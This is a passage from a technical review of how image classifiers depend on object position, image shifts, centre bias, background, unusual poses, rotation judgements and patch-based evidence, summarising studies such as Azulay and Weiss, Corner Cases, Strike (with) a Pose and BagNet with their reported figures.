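Full convolution may be less effective on photographs. The zeros blend into the black background of the Red-Green images, but they create an abrupt edge around a photograph. Equal counts ensure that no response drops out before pooling, but they do not hide that edge. When Islam and colleagues padded their extra layer and applied it to raw photographs, one row of zeros raised the correlation with the left-to-right map to 0.27, and two rows, as in full convolution, raised it to 0.40. In Kayhan and van Gemert's tests on 200 ImageNet classes, full convolution reduced networks' sensitivity to shifts but did not eliminate it. ResNet-34 gave the same answer for two differently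 shifted versions of an image 90.1% of the time, up from 87.6%.

Removing padding does not solve the problem either, as the valid convolution shows, and it can make a network worse at ignoring position. Islam and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to classify small images pasted at different positions on a large white canvas. With a 13 × 13 grid of positions, it scored 79.7% with zero padding and 24.9% without. They concluded that the network needed border information to handle objects far from the edge.

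### Position codes in transformers

A vision transformer receives a position code for every patch, so it doesn't need borders to locate objects. *What DINO saw* (Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of code. An absolute code is a list of numbers, learned or computed from a formula, that the network adds to each patch once, at the start. Rotary codes rotate the lists of numbers that attention compares. The angle of rotation depends on each patch's position, so the comparison depends on the distance and direction between two patches. A third method, ALiBi, lowers the attention between two patches in proportion to the distance between them.

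A single attention layer can learn absolute location from rotary codes, even though these codes are relative. Pawlowsky and colleagues trained one to turn fixed random input into a grid of coordinates. It succeeded with absolute and rotary codes but failed with ALiBi and with no code.

They then tried to predict each patch's coordinates from the features of large trained models, using microscope images of materials that have no natural top or bottom. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. DINOv3, which uses rotary codes, scored 0.97, and its predecessor DINOv2 scored 0.86. *INSID3*, a 2026 study of segmentation, also found a stronger position signal in DINOv3 than in DINOv2. Both DINO models learn from images without labels. A transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored only 0.07, and CLIP's image encoder scored 0.12. Having a position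 code does not determine how much location information the features retain, and the training task seems to matter a great deal.

In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) compared architectures by planting a shortcut in every training image, a white square of four by four pixels placed in a different position for each class. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two similar datasets. All the networks were nearly perfect on test images with the square. Without it, transformers lost the most accuracy, followed by fully connected networks and then convolutional networks. Higher learning rates made the drop larger.

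In a later version, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) added transformers without position codes, but their abstract and results section disagree about these models. In the abstract, they describe them as especially prone to ignoring the real image content. In the results section, they report that transformers with position codes were the most susceptible and that those without came close to the convolutional networks. The results section fits the mechanism better. Every class had the same white square, so only the square's position indicated the label, and attention without position codes does not use the layout of the patches.

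A weakness of the experiment is that its test images contain no square. A network may do badly on them because it relied on the square's position, or because it was never trained on images without a square. Moving the square to another class's position would have distinguished between these explanations, much as swapping the positions did in the Red-Green experiment.

### Why a one-pixel shift can change the answer

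Position can also affect a classifier's output without favouring any class. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) moved 1,000 ImageNet photographs by one pixel, a change people could not see, and counted how often the top prediction changed. When they shrank the photographs and placed them in a black frame, the prediction changed 29% of the time for one version of ResNet-50 and 20% for another. With ordinary crops, the rates for the same two versions were 14% and 6%.

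The main architectural cause is subsampling, which keeps, for instance, every second value of a feature map and discards the rest. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) gives an example with the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Taking the maximum of each successive pair gives 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the row by one place, to 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, changes the result to 1, 1, 1, 1. The average over all positions doubles from 0.5 to 1, although the pattern is the same.

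A network's output is guaranteed to stay the same only when the image shifts by a multiple of the total subsampling factor. In InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks that Azulay and Weiss tested, that factor is 60 in each direction, so the guarantee covers one shift in 3,600. A network without subsampling avoids this limit. They trained one on the small CIFAR-10 images, and it was perfectly stable and about as accurate as its ordinary counterpart, but this design requires too much computation for large images.

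A remedy that takes less computation is to blur each map before subsampling, so that the values that remain also reflect their discarded neighbours. Azulay and Weiss give an example with one active position in a row of seven. Blurring with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and keeping every second value gives 0, 4, 4, 0. If the active position moves by one place, the result is 1, 6, 1, 0. Both rows add up to 8, so a final sum over positions would not change. But if a non-linear step first removes all values except those above 5, the first row becomes all zeros and the second keeps its 6, so the sum again depends on position. In Azulay and Weiss's tests, networks with blurring still changed their answer about 15% of the time on shrunken photographs.

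*Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) therefore redesigned the non-linear steps as well, and obtained a network that is invariant even to shifts by a fraction of a pixel. Such guarantees hold for cyclic shifts, in which the column that leaves on one side comes back on the other. When a camera turns slightly, new content enters instead. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, imitated this by cutting neighbouring crops from a larger photograph. They recorded how often at least one of the possible one-pixel shifts changed the label:

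| Model | Images whose label changed | Images whose nearest neighbour changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 15% | 43% |
| DINOv2 | 7% | 38% |
| Alias-free convolutional network | 3% | 10% |

The last column compares embeddings. For each image, Shifman and Weiss found the most similar of 1,300 images from the same class and checked whether a shift changed the match. Their figure of about 40% for large modern models is the share of images whose match changed, not the share misclassified. Their simple repair uses a fixed scoring rule to choose a crop before classification, so that two shifted versions of a photograph usually yield the same crop. For DINOv2, this reduced the share of changed labels to 1.3% but lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 82.7%. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reports better stability under such realistic shifts than the other transformers it tested.

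Azulay and Weiss attribute this sensitivity to shifts to both architecture and training data. The networks learned to tolerate shifts mainly for images that resembled the training set, even though training usually includes random crops that change where objects appear in each photograph. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer for test photographs that were very similar to their ten nearest training images, but it did so nearly 30% of the time for the least typical photographs. ImageNet's photographs follow strong conventions about position and size. Almost every picture of a Tibetan terrier, for example, is a close-up with the dog's face in the middle, so the training set has few examples of small or off-centre terriers.

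### Centre bias

The habit of centring the subject may also affect models trained on web images. In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 CLIP-family models on photographs of a small object on, under or beside a piece of furniture. The models chose from four descriptions, and the correct one named both objects. Accuracy was 17.5 to 56 percentage points higher when the small object was on the furniture, which put it near the centre of the image, than when it was under or beside it.

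The objects in these photographs differ in apparent size as well as position, and a mug on a table is a more familiar sight than a mug under one. Chew and colleagues therefore also placed single objects of a fixed size on textured backgrounds. With the smallest objects, four models' average accuracy was 25.5% at the centre and 22.1% in the outer ring. This gap is much smaller than those in the photographs, which suggests that an off-centre position reduces accuracy most when a larger object occupies the middle.

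Chew and colleagues trace the bias toward central objects to pooling. In many CLIP models, an extra token gathers information from all the patches through attention, and its final values become the image's embedding. In their examples, this token attended mostly to the centre, while other patches still attended to the objects near the edge. When the researchers stopped the token from attending to itself and scaled up its attention to the patches, accuracy on off-centre objects rose by an average of 8.9 points across four models, but the average gap between centre and off-centre accuracy fell only from 36.3 to 32.0 points. The change did not alter the balance between central and outer patches, so it was a weak test of their explanation.

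CLIP favours the centre even though its patch features revealed very little about location in the coordinate scores above. A model can therefore depend on position even when its patches do not encode coordinates in an easily readable form.

### Corner Cases: position, size and background

An object that is small or off-centre leaves more room for other cues. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, studied how position and size affect a classifier's reliance on the background. They first measured how ImageNet's photographs are composed, using the boxes that annotators had drawn around the objects. For a class $c$ with $M$ images and $N$ objects in each, they define a centre score and a size score:

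$$C_c = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(1 - \lVert I_i - O_{ij}\rVert_\infty\right) \qquad S_c = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{h_{ij}\,w_{ij}}{H_i\,W_i}$$

Here $I_i$ is the centre of the image, $O_{ij}$ is the centre of the object's box, and the double bars with the infinity sign mean the larger of the horizontal and vertical distances between them. If positions are fractions of the frame, an object 80% of the way across and 60% of the way down is 0.3 and 0.1 from the centre, so its score is 0.7. The size score is the box's share of the image area. Most ImageNet classes were highly centred, with boxes that filled about half the image on average, and objects rarely appeared in the corners.

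Next, Fatima and colleagues erased the objects and filled the holes with plausible background. A classifier that still predicts the right class must be using the surroundings. Correct predictions were more common for classes with low centre and size scores, but the correlation was weak. The researchers attribute this to differences in how hard the classes are to recognise in the first place.

For the main experiment, they cut out each object's bounding box, resized it to 56, 84 or 112 pixels square, and pasted it onto a 224 by 224 pixel background. The object went either in the centre or in the top right corner. The background was either the object's own, with the original object erased, or a random one from another image. This gives four groups at each size. The table shows results for two of the five classifiers in the main comparison.

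| Classifier | Object size (pixels) | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 112 | 79.8% | 76.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| | 84 | 74.4% | 70.1% | 50.8% | 46.5% |
| | 56 | 59.6% | 50.1% | 20.2% | 15.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 112 | 72.4% | 70.2% | 55.9% | 55.6% |
| | 84 | 62.2% | 56.8% | 23.4% | 24.2% |
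| | 56 | 45.8% | 36.7% | 11.8% | 6.8% |

On the ordinary ImageNet test, ConvNeXt-Base scores 85.9% and ResNet-50 scores 80.2%. Size affected accuracy much more than position did. On a random background, shrinking a central object from 112 to 56 pixels lowered ConvNeXt-Base's accuracy by 47 percentage points, while moving the 112-pixel object to the corner lowered it by less than 7. The background's influence also grew as the object shrank. Replacing the object's own background with a random one lowered ConvNeXt-Base's accuracy by 12 points for large central objects and 39 points for small ones. This agrees with the earlier finding that networks rely more on whatever covers more of the image.

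Position can matter more when the background is misleading enough. In a second version of the data, the objects were mostly dogs, and the backgrounds came from classes that a classifier can recognise without seeing the object, such as snorkel, gondola and volleyball. ConvNeXt-Base scored 45.4% on the largest objects in the centre and 17.0% on the largest objects in the corner. It scored 1% on the smallest objects in the corner. Not every classifier followed this pattern, and one scored slightly higher on the largest objects in the corner than in the centre.

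The background is the only shortcut in these test images, because neither a corner position nor a small size is correlated with any class. An unusual position or size makes the object harder for the classifier to use, so it classifies the image by the background instead.

Stronger data augmentation (random alteration of the training images) did not solve the problem. Fatima and colleagues compared a plain ResNet-50 with one whose training recipe erased parts of images and mixed images together. The recipe raised ordinary test accuracy from 76.1% to 80.3% and helped whenever the object had its own background. For objects in the corner of a random background, accuracy fell at every size, from 46.6% to 36.4% for the largest. For central objects on random backgrounds, accuracy rose at the two smaller sizes but fell slightly at the largest, from 46.6% to 45.1%, although the researchers write that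 it rose for central objects.

The researchers also tried two standard remedies for spurious correlations. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network, finds the training images the network misclassifies, and trains again with extra copies of them. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) refits only the last layer of a trained network, using equal numbers of images from every group. They sorted the twelve combinations of size, position and background into easy, medium and hard. The easy combinations, medium-sized and large objects on their own backgrounds, made up 80% of the training images. The hard ones were small and medium-sized objects on random backgrounds.

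| Training of ResNet-50 | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 65.4% | 48.5% | 16.5% |
| Ordinary further training on the new images | 74.8% | 66.7% | 57.6% |
| JTT | 60.9% | 53.1% | 46.5% |
| DFR | 72.5% | 65.7% | 59.8% |

Most of the improvement on hard images came from ordinary training that included some of them. DFR added about two points on hard images and lost about two on easy ones, while JTT did worse than ordinary training everywhere.

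Training on equal numbers of all twelve combinations worked best. It reduced the difference in accuracy between centre and corner to 1.5 points or less at every size, so adding the missing examples nearly eliminated the effect of position for this one corner. Size still affected accuracy, which on random backgrounds was about 75% for the largest objects and 54% for the smallest. Part of that gap may come from lost detail, because an object 56 pixels wide contains a quarter as many pixels as one 112 pixels wide, but nobody measured how well people recognise the same images.

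These numbers apply to artificial pictures. The pasted boxes include a little of their old background, and squeezing every box into a square distorts long objects. The researchers tested only the top right corner, so it is unknown whether a network trained on objects there would work on objects in the bottom left.

### When position is real evidence

Position can be a useful cue. Sofas tend to be near the bottom of a photograph and the sky near the top, and Kayhan and van Gemert accept that a network should use location when it really distinguishes the classes. They think the difficulty is stopping networks from using accidental correlations that arise from too little data. Their ImageNet results fit this view. With 50 training images per class, full convolution raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 26.4% to 31.1%, but with a large training set the two kinds of padding performed about equally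 well.

Azulay and Weiss add that forcing complete invariance may lower accuracy on photographs that follow the usual conventions. That loss would count as a defect on an i.i.d. test, even if the position cue is useless elsewhere. Whether to keep the cue depends on why position and label go together and whether that reason will still apply where people use the classifier. For example, the sky is at the top of any upright outdoor photograph, while a star is in the top right only because an experimenter put it there.

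Pawlowsky and colleagues give examples from microscopy, where position can be informative if a material has layers or if the equipment never moves. They suggest starting from features that carry little position information and adding coordinates back when a task needs them, so that the person building the classifier decides whether it can use position.

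## Why unusual viewpoints and orientations cause errors

Shifting an object moves its pixels but leaves their pattern intact, whereas turning the object changes the pattern. If it turns in the plane of the picture, like a photograph rotated on a table, the same surfaces stay in view but their edges point in new directions. If it turns in depth, some surfaces disappear and others appear. Convolutional filters are equivariant to shifts but not to turns, so a classifier has to learn from pictures what a bus looks like on its side, and people rarely take such pictures.

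### A search over poses

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, tested this with 3D computer models of 30 objects, each from a different ImageNet class, such as school bus, fire engine and traffic light. Six numbers set an object's pose: its horizontal position, vertical position and depth, and its angles of yaw (turning left or right), pitch (tipping forwards or backwards) and roll (tipping sideways). A renderer, which turns a 3D scene into an image, drew each pose against plain grey so that the classifier could not use scenery as a clue. The main classifier was Inception-v3, a convolutional network that correctly classifies 77% of ImageNet photographs. It correctly classified 83% of ordinary upright views of the 30 models, so the artificial look of the images did not seriously hinder it.

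The experimenters then looked for poses that would make the classifier choose a particular wrong class $t$:

$$w^* = \arg\max_{w} f_t(R(w;\phi))$$

Here $w$ is the pose, and $\phi$ is everything held fixed, including the object's shape and the lighting. $R$ is the renderer, and $f_t$ is the probability the classifier gives class $t$. Because the search never edits pixels directly, each result shows an intact object in a pose that a camera could in principle capture.

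They compared three search methods. Random search draws many poses and keeps the one with the highest probability for the target. The second method estimates how the loss $\mathcal{L}$ for the target class changes with each pose parameter, by rendering the object with that parameter slightly raised and slightly lowered:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} \approx \frac{\mathcal{L}(w_i + h/2) - \mathcal{L}(w_i - h/2)}{h}$$

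Three methods were used to search for poses that would make the classifier give an object a chosen wrong label. The first was random search. The second estimated the gradient of the loss by changing each pose parameter slightly ($h$ = 0.001), took a small step that lowered the loss, and repeated this 100 times. It stored each angle as a cosine and a sine so that 359° and 1° counted as neighbours, which made nine parameters and 18 renderings per step. The third used a special renderer that supplied approximate gradients directly. Both gradient methods started from the best pose of a random search because the probability of the target label has many separate peaks. The targets were the 50 wrong labels that each object most often received in random poses. The median success rates were 78% for random search, 92% for the estimated gradients and 32% for the renderer's own gradients, which were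 noisy. The 32% is not strictly comparable with the other rates because the two renderers differed slightly.

In the best-known result, Alcorn and colleagues sampled three million random poses per object without using gradients. For the median object, Inception-v3 classified only 3.09% of poses correctly. The figure was 0.29% for the jeep, 3.48% for the school bus and 49.88% for the umbrella. Correct classifications were concentrated at certain angles and where the object was close to the camera, while confident mistakes were spread almost evenly across all poses.

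These errors look more like the result of a gap in the training data than of a single shortcut. A network that classifies stars and moons by location makes one predictable mistake, but here the median object received 240 different wrong labels with at least 70% confidence. The experimenters searched the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class for neighbours of a failing pose and found none that looked similar. The wrong labels still followed a pattern. For a typical object, the lists of the 50 most frequent labels under bright, medium and dark lighting overlapped by 47%, so certain poses probably resemble certain other classes.

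Small turns could also cause errors. The experimenters started from poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly and changed one parameter at a time. The smallest turn that produced an error was typically about 10° in yaw, 8° in pitch and 9° in roll. The starting poses came from the random sample, so many were probably close to failing already, and the result doesn't show that a 10° turn makes a bus in an ordinary photograph unrecognisable. Accuracy was 83% on the ordinary views, which covered a full circle of yaw.

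### What the 3% figure measures

The 3% accuracy was measured on a mix of poses that no photographer would choose. Alcorn and colleagues drew the depth evenly from a range of 28 units. They give the camera's position only for the second renderer, which they set up to match the first. In that renderer, the object was 2 to 30 units from the camera. The ordinary views used distances of 4, 6 and 8. If the range was the same for the main test, nearly 80% of the random poses put the object farther away than any ordinary view did, and in half of them it appeared at most half as tall as in the most distant ordinary view.

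Some of the random images were probably also ambiguous. The jeep, moving van, beach wagon and minivan had the lowest scores, and they are hard to tell from other vehicles when small or seen from below. Nobody measured how many of the three million images a person could identify.

Size is unlikely to explain all the errors. When the experimenters repeated the procedure with three soccer balls, Inception-v3 was wrong on only 4% to 5% of the images. The balls varied in distance as much as the bus did, but a ball looks much the same from every side. Soccer balls may be easier to recognise at a small size than buses are, but the contrast still suggests that rotation caused many of the errors on the bus. Error rates for a volleyball and a ping-pong ball were close to 50%, though many of the wrong labels were for similar objects, such as "golf ball".

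Error rates for transfer between networks also need to be compared with a baseline. AlexNet, an older network, misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence, and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. But AlexNet also misclassified 99.7% of random poses, so its transfer rate is almost no evidence of shared weaknesses. The results for YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different set of photographs, are more informative. It was right on 81% of the poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly and on 24.5% of those that Inception-v3 had misclassified.

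Alcorn and colleagues then tried to close the coverage gap by retraining AlexNet on ImageNet plus 1,300 misclassified images of each of the 30 objects. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, but on seven new objects from the same classes it fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. The network had learned the individual objects in many poses, but this hardly helped it recognize another bus or bench. Alcorn and colleagues suspect that the grey background separated the added images from ImageNet's photographs and that non-geometric details were enough to tell the 30 objects apart, which would mean that the added images had created a new shortcut.

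### Larger networks and larger training sets

Later networks do much better. *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2023) tested 38 of them on 17 objects, rotated about one axis at a time and kept at a constant size. On average, accuracy was 29.5 percentage points lower on the rotated objects than on upright ones. The smallest drop was 14.5 points, for Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, a large convolutional network trained on 300 million images.

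A further test came closer to the conditions of the 3% result. Abbas and Deny turned the objects about all three axes at once and also changed their size. The best network still classified 75% of the images correctly, while other networks lost up to 78 points. A simple rule predicted most of these results:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{turned and rescaled}) \approx P(\text{correct} \mid \text{turned}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{rescaled})$$

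For example, a network that is right on 80% of turned objects and 70% of rescaled ones should be right on about 56% of objects that are both. Several modest weaknesses can therefore produce a very low score when a test varies everything at once, as the earlier one did.

More training data helped, but only in large enough networks. A smaller version of the best network, Noisy Student, trained on the same 300 million images, did no better than many networks with far smaller training sets. SWAG, trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, did not beat Noisy Student, possibly because Noisy Student's training included rotated and slanted copies of its images. These copies made it very robust when a whole picture was rotated, but less so when only the object turned, which can reveal parts missing from the original photograph, such as a bus's underside.

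When an object was rotated in the image plane, weaker networks did better if the background stayed upright, which suggests that they were relying on the background to identify the object. The best networks did better if the background rotated with the object.

Everyday photographs are easier to classify than these renderings. Abbas and Deny also tested frames from videos in which people walked around real objects. Average accuracy was only 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same categories, and four networks did nearly as well on the frames as on the photographs. People filming an object often show its back but seldom turn it upside down.

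### People and networks on the same images

A classifier may score low because the views are ambiguous, so a fair test also needs human results. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested people and models on 147 rendered images of 51 objects. Each person or model had to choose between two names for the object, so guessing would give 50%. In one session, each person saw the images for as long as they liked. In another, flickering noise replaced each image after 40 or 150 milliseconds.

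| Observer | Upright objects | Turned objects |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100% | 70.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

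Humans scored 98.9%, so very few of the images were ambiguous, at least to someone choosing between two names. Naming the objects without a list might have been harder. The vision networks scored between 91% and 100% on objects turned 10° from upright, so the rendering was not their problem.

The choice of images favoured people and exaggerated their lead over the networks. Ollikka and colleagues had selected 45 of the 96 turned images because Noisy Student misclassified them, and they took the wrong answer option from that network's predictions. (They say Noisy Student fails on 14.5% of random poses, but in Abbas and Deny's results that figure is the drop in accuracy when objects were turned about a single axis.) People still led on the 51 turned images that Noisy Student had classified correctly, scoring nearly 100% while the best of the five vision networks scored 82%.

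With only 40 milliseconds to see each image, people scored about as low as the networks but made different mistakes. The networks tended to label a turned stretcher "matchstick", apparently because of its legs, while most people recognised it from its overall structure. People found a jellyfish hard to tell from a lampshade at this speed, whereas the networks identified it correctly, perhaps because of the pattern on its surface. People did better with unlimited time, taking two seconds on average. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that signals passing back and forth within the brain may explain why extra time helps. The networks they tested run a fixed sequence of steps for every image. But longer viewing also gives people more visual information, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

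Gemini's score shows that an artificial system can identify these objects almost as well as people can. On the images chosen to make Noisy Student fail, Gemini scored only 4.7 points lower than on the other turned images, compared with an average gap of 26 points for the five vision networks.

It is less clear why Gemini did so well. The format of the question doesn't fully explain it. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, receives the two names with the picture and might use them to narrow its answer, while a conventional classifier scores a thousand fixed classes without using the question. But GPT-4o and Claude received the same names and scored much lower, and SigLIP, a successor to CLIP that only compares embeddings, came within a point of GPT-4o. Gemini may have trained on more images of turned objects. It may also have trained on images of these very objects,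 since the 3D models were available online, but other companies could have used them too. Google has published too little about the training to determine the cause.

Later evidence on recognition is also fairly favourable. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 51 tests, most of them developed for patients with possible brain damage. The models matched or exceeded healthy adults at naming plainly drawn objects but did badly at comparing the lengths and orientations of lines. They did not do significantly worse on tests of recognition from different views than on plain recognition. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) reports that the open model Gemma-3 gave inconsistent descriptions of rotated images until it was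 trained further on rotated examples. The commercial models in these comparisons date from 2024, so the scores may understate what current models can do.

### Unseen combinations of category and viewpoint

No training set can show every object from every side. A classifier would need fewer images if it could learn about side views from some cars and apply that knowledge to other cars. *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (Madan, Henry and colleagues, 2020) tested whether convolutional networks do this.

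One dataset shows five car models in realistic rendered streets, from five ranges of viewpoint between front and side, for a total of 25 combinations. The experimenters set aside five combinations for testing, with each car and each viewpoint appearing exactly once among them. They trained networks to identify both the car and the viewpoint, using some or all of the other 20 combinations. The training set always had 3,400 images, so a network trained on 10 combinations had about 340 images of each, and one trained on all 20 had about 170.

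Training on more combinations, with the same amount of data, made the networks better on unseen ones but slightly worse on new images of the combinations they had trained on. Networks trained on the less varied set would therefore have done better on an i.i.d. test. The results were similar for photographs of toy vehicles and for digits that varied in position, size or rotation.

Madan and colleagues started with the viewpoints nearest the missing one and added increasingly distant ones, and accuracy on the unseen combinations still rose. This test addresses the objection that a larger selection of views is more likely to include one close to the missing view.

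How the network divided its work also mattered. Two separate networks, one for the car and one for the viewpoint, did far better on unseen combinations than a single network that shared its layers between the tasks. To explain this, Madan and colleagues measured how specialised each unit in the last convolutional layer was. For a unit that responds to a car model, let $\hat{a}$ be its average response to that model and $\bar{a}$ its average response to the others, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its selectivity $S$, invariance $I$ and specialisation $\Gamma$ are

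$$S = \frac{\hat{a} - \bar{a}}{\hat{a} + \bar{a}}, \qquad I = 1 - (a_{\max} - a_{\min}), \qquad \Gamma = \sqrt{S\,I}$$

where $a_{\max}$ and $a_{\min}$ are its strongest and weakest average responses to the preferred model from any viewpoint. Suppose a unit's responses to one car range from 0.8 to 1.0 and average 0.9, while its average response to the other cars is 0.2. Its selectivity is then 0.64, its invariance is 0.8 and its specialisation is about 0.71. Specialisation rose along with accuracy on unseen combinations and was higher in the separate networks. This is a correlation, but it suggests why sharing was harmful. A network that only has to name the car can discard the viewpoint, while a shared network has to preserve it for the other task.

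Variety can therefore make up for missing views, but this experiment was an easier test than Alcorn and colleagues' retraining. Its main test showed the same five car models as the training images, whereas the retrained AlexNet failed on new objects. Adding combinations also weakens the correlation between car and viewpoint, so some of the improvement may come from removing a shortcut rather than from better coverage. The more varied training sets also showed every car from several sides. In Eulig and colleagues' benchmark, by contrast, one class kept a fixed appearance, and variety in the other classes gave it almost no protection.

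### Rare views and ambiguous views

Comparing networks with one another offers a way to separate rare views from ambiguous ones. Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, began by measuring how quickly a network's embedding changes as the camera moves. For a view $v$, the instability score is

$$\text{ins}_f(v) = \frac{1}{|N(v,r)|}\sum_{u \in N(v,r)} d_f\big(f(v), f(u)\big)$$

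The set $N(v,r)$ contains the views within a small distance $r$ of $v$, and $f$ gives the embedding of each view. The cosine distance between two embeddings, $d_f$, is zero when they point in the same direction and grows with the angle between them. If a view has two neighbours at cosine distances of 0.02 and 0.04, its score is 0.03. The researchers called a view unstable if it scored higher than 97% of all views.

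They applied this to nine networks, using videos of real objects and renderings of 8,200 household products at every 5° around a circle. A painting seen exactly edge-on is a typical unstable view, because it shrinks to a line that widens as soon as the camera moves. An automatic procedure divided each network's unstable embeddings into two clusters. They labelled the tighter cluster "accidental" (ambiguous, in the sense used here) and the other "out-of-distribution" (rare).

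The table shows CLIP's accuracy on these views. The first two columns are for CLIP matching images to category names without further training. The last is for a linear classifier trained on CLIP's embeddings.

| View | Products, correct name among the top five | Filmed objects, top name correct | Products, trained linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 68.7% | 78.6% | 89.6% |
| Rare | 42.6% | 68.5% | 74.0% |
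| Ambiguous | 3.0% | 48.4% | 63.2% |

CLIP almost never named the products correctly from ambiguous views, but the linear classifier did 63% of the time. This is likely because only flat objects shrink to a line, so a thin line in a product catalogue suggests a painting or a mirror. If so, an ambiguous view can still contain some evidence of an object's category even when it hides the object's structure. Using thin lines this way would help only where the mix of objects is similar to the catalogue's.

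The networks overlapped much more on ambiguous views than on rare ones. Michalkiewicz and colleagues divided the number of views that two networks both placed in a category by the number that at least one of them did. The average was 0.52 for ambiguous views and 0.12 for rare ones. If each network placed 100 views in each category, two networks would share about 68 ambiguous views and 21 rare ones. The difference makes sense because a painting seen edge-on appears as a line whichever network classifies it, while which views are unfamiliar depends on each network's training data.

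If one network misclassifies a view that others classify correctly, the cause is therefore more likely to be a gap in its training coverage than an ambiguous view. But the categories are rough. The researchers used the clusters to infer which views were rare, without counting training images, and the filmed views also included blurred and partly hidden objects. A person labeled 2,000 product views as accidental or non-accidental, and CLIP's clusters matched only 69% of those labels.

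### Judging how far an object has turned

Recognising a turned object and judging its angle are different tasks. A classifier whose output stayed the same however an object was turned would name every object correctly but give no information about its angle. Poor judgement of angles is therefore not evidence of poor recognition, although some benchmarks for vision-language models measure only how well a model judges angles.

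Models have difficulty even with quarter turns in the plane of the image. In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) asked models whether a photograph was upright or rotated anticlockwise by 90°, 180° or 270°. GPT-4o was right on 99% of upright photographs and 93% of upside-down ones, but on 69% of those rotated by 90° and only 19% of those rotated by 270°. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably distinguish the two quarter turns either, while people averaged over 97% in every orientation. Further training made one model better at recognising upside-down images, but each gain at 90° came with a loss at 270°, and vice versa.

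Turns in depth are harder still. In *Rotated, but How Far?*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models pairs of views of the same object. GPT-5.4 was 97.9% accurate at detecting whether the object had turned, but only 53.1% accurate at classifying the turn as small, medium or large. People scored 88.9% on that second task, and guessing would score 33.3%. People also struggled to choose the exact angle from nine options, scoring 56.5% to GPT-5.4's 34.6%. In *Seeing Isn't Orienting*, Tasnim, Nichols and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on a broader set of questions about orientation. The best model scored 54.2% on coarse judgements and 45.0% on fine ones.

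People usually made small errors on exact angles, such as answering 30° when the correct angle was 45°. Three open models that Wang and colleagues examined closely answered 0°, 90° or 180° at least 91.8% of the time, although the correct angles covered nine values. When the researchers removed the images, the share was at least 97.5%, so the preference comes largely from the text side of the model. The models' answers of 0° were accurate, but their answers of 90° were right only about as often as random guesses would be.

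The models still contained some information about the angle. Wang and colleagues trained linear probes on the internal values each model uses to compute its answer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probes scored 17 to 19 points higher than the models' own answers at classifying turns as small, medium or large, but at most 1.4 points higher at identifying exact angles. The researchers then trained a small decoder to extract coarse information about the turn from each model's image features and added it to the prompt as text. This raised average accuracy across their eight tasks by 7.9 to 12.6 percentage points without changing the models' weights.

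## Whether classifiers use the arrangement of an object's parts

A bus lying on its side still has its wheels, windows and doors in the right places relative to one another. A classifier that recognised buses by that arrangement might cope with unusual poses better than most networks do. But classifiers rarely need the arrangement for ordinary photographs. Few things other than vehicles have wheels, windows and headlights, so a classifier can often recognise a bus by finding those parts anywhere in the picture.

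### Adding up evidence from patches

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) measures how well a network can classify images from small patches while ignoring how the patches are arranged. Its network, BagNet, is a ResNet-50 in which one-by-one filters replace many of the three-by-three filters, so that each unit in the last convolutional layer receives input from a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels square. A linear classifier turns the features of each patch into evidence for every class. The network averages this evidence over all patches and applies the softmax function. The name comes from "bag of words", a way of classifying documents by counting their words and ignoring the order.

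Suppose that an image has only four patches, and that the network assigns them the following evidence (the figures are invented).

| Patch | Evidence for "bicycle" | Evidence for "pram" |
|---|---|---|
| Front wheel | 2 | 1 |
| Back wheel | 2 | 1 |
| Saddle | 1 | 0 |
| Handlebar | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 0.75 |

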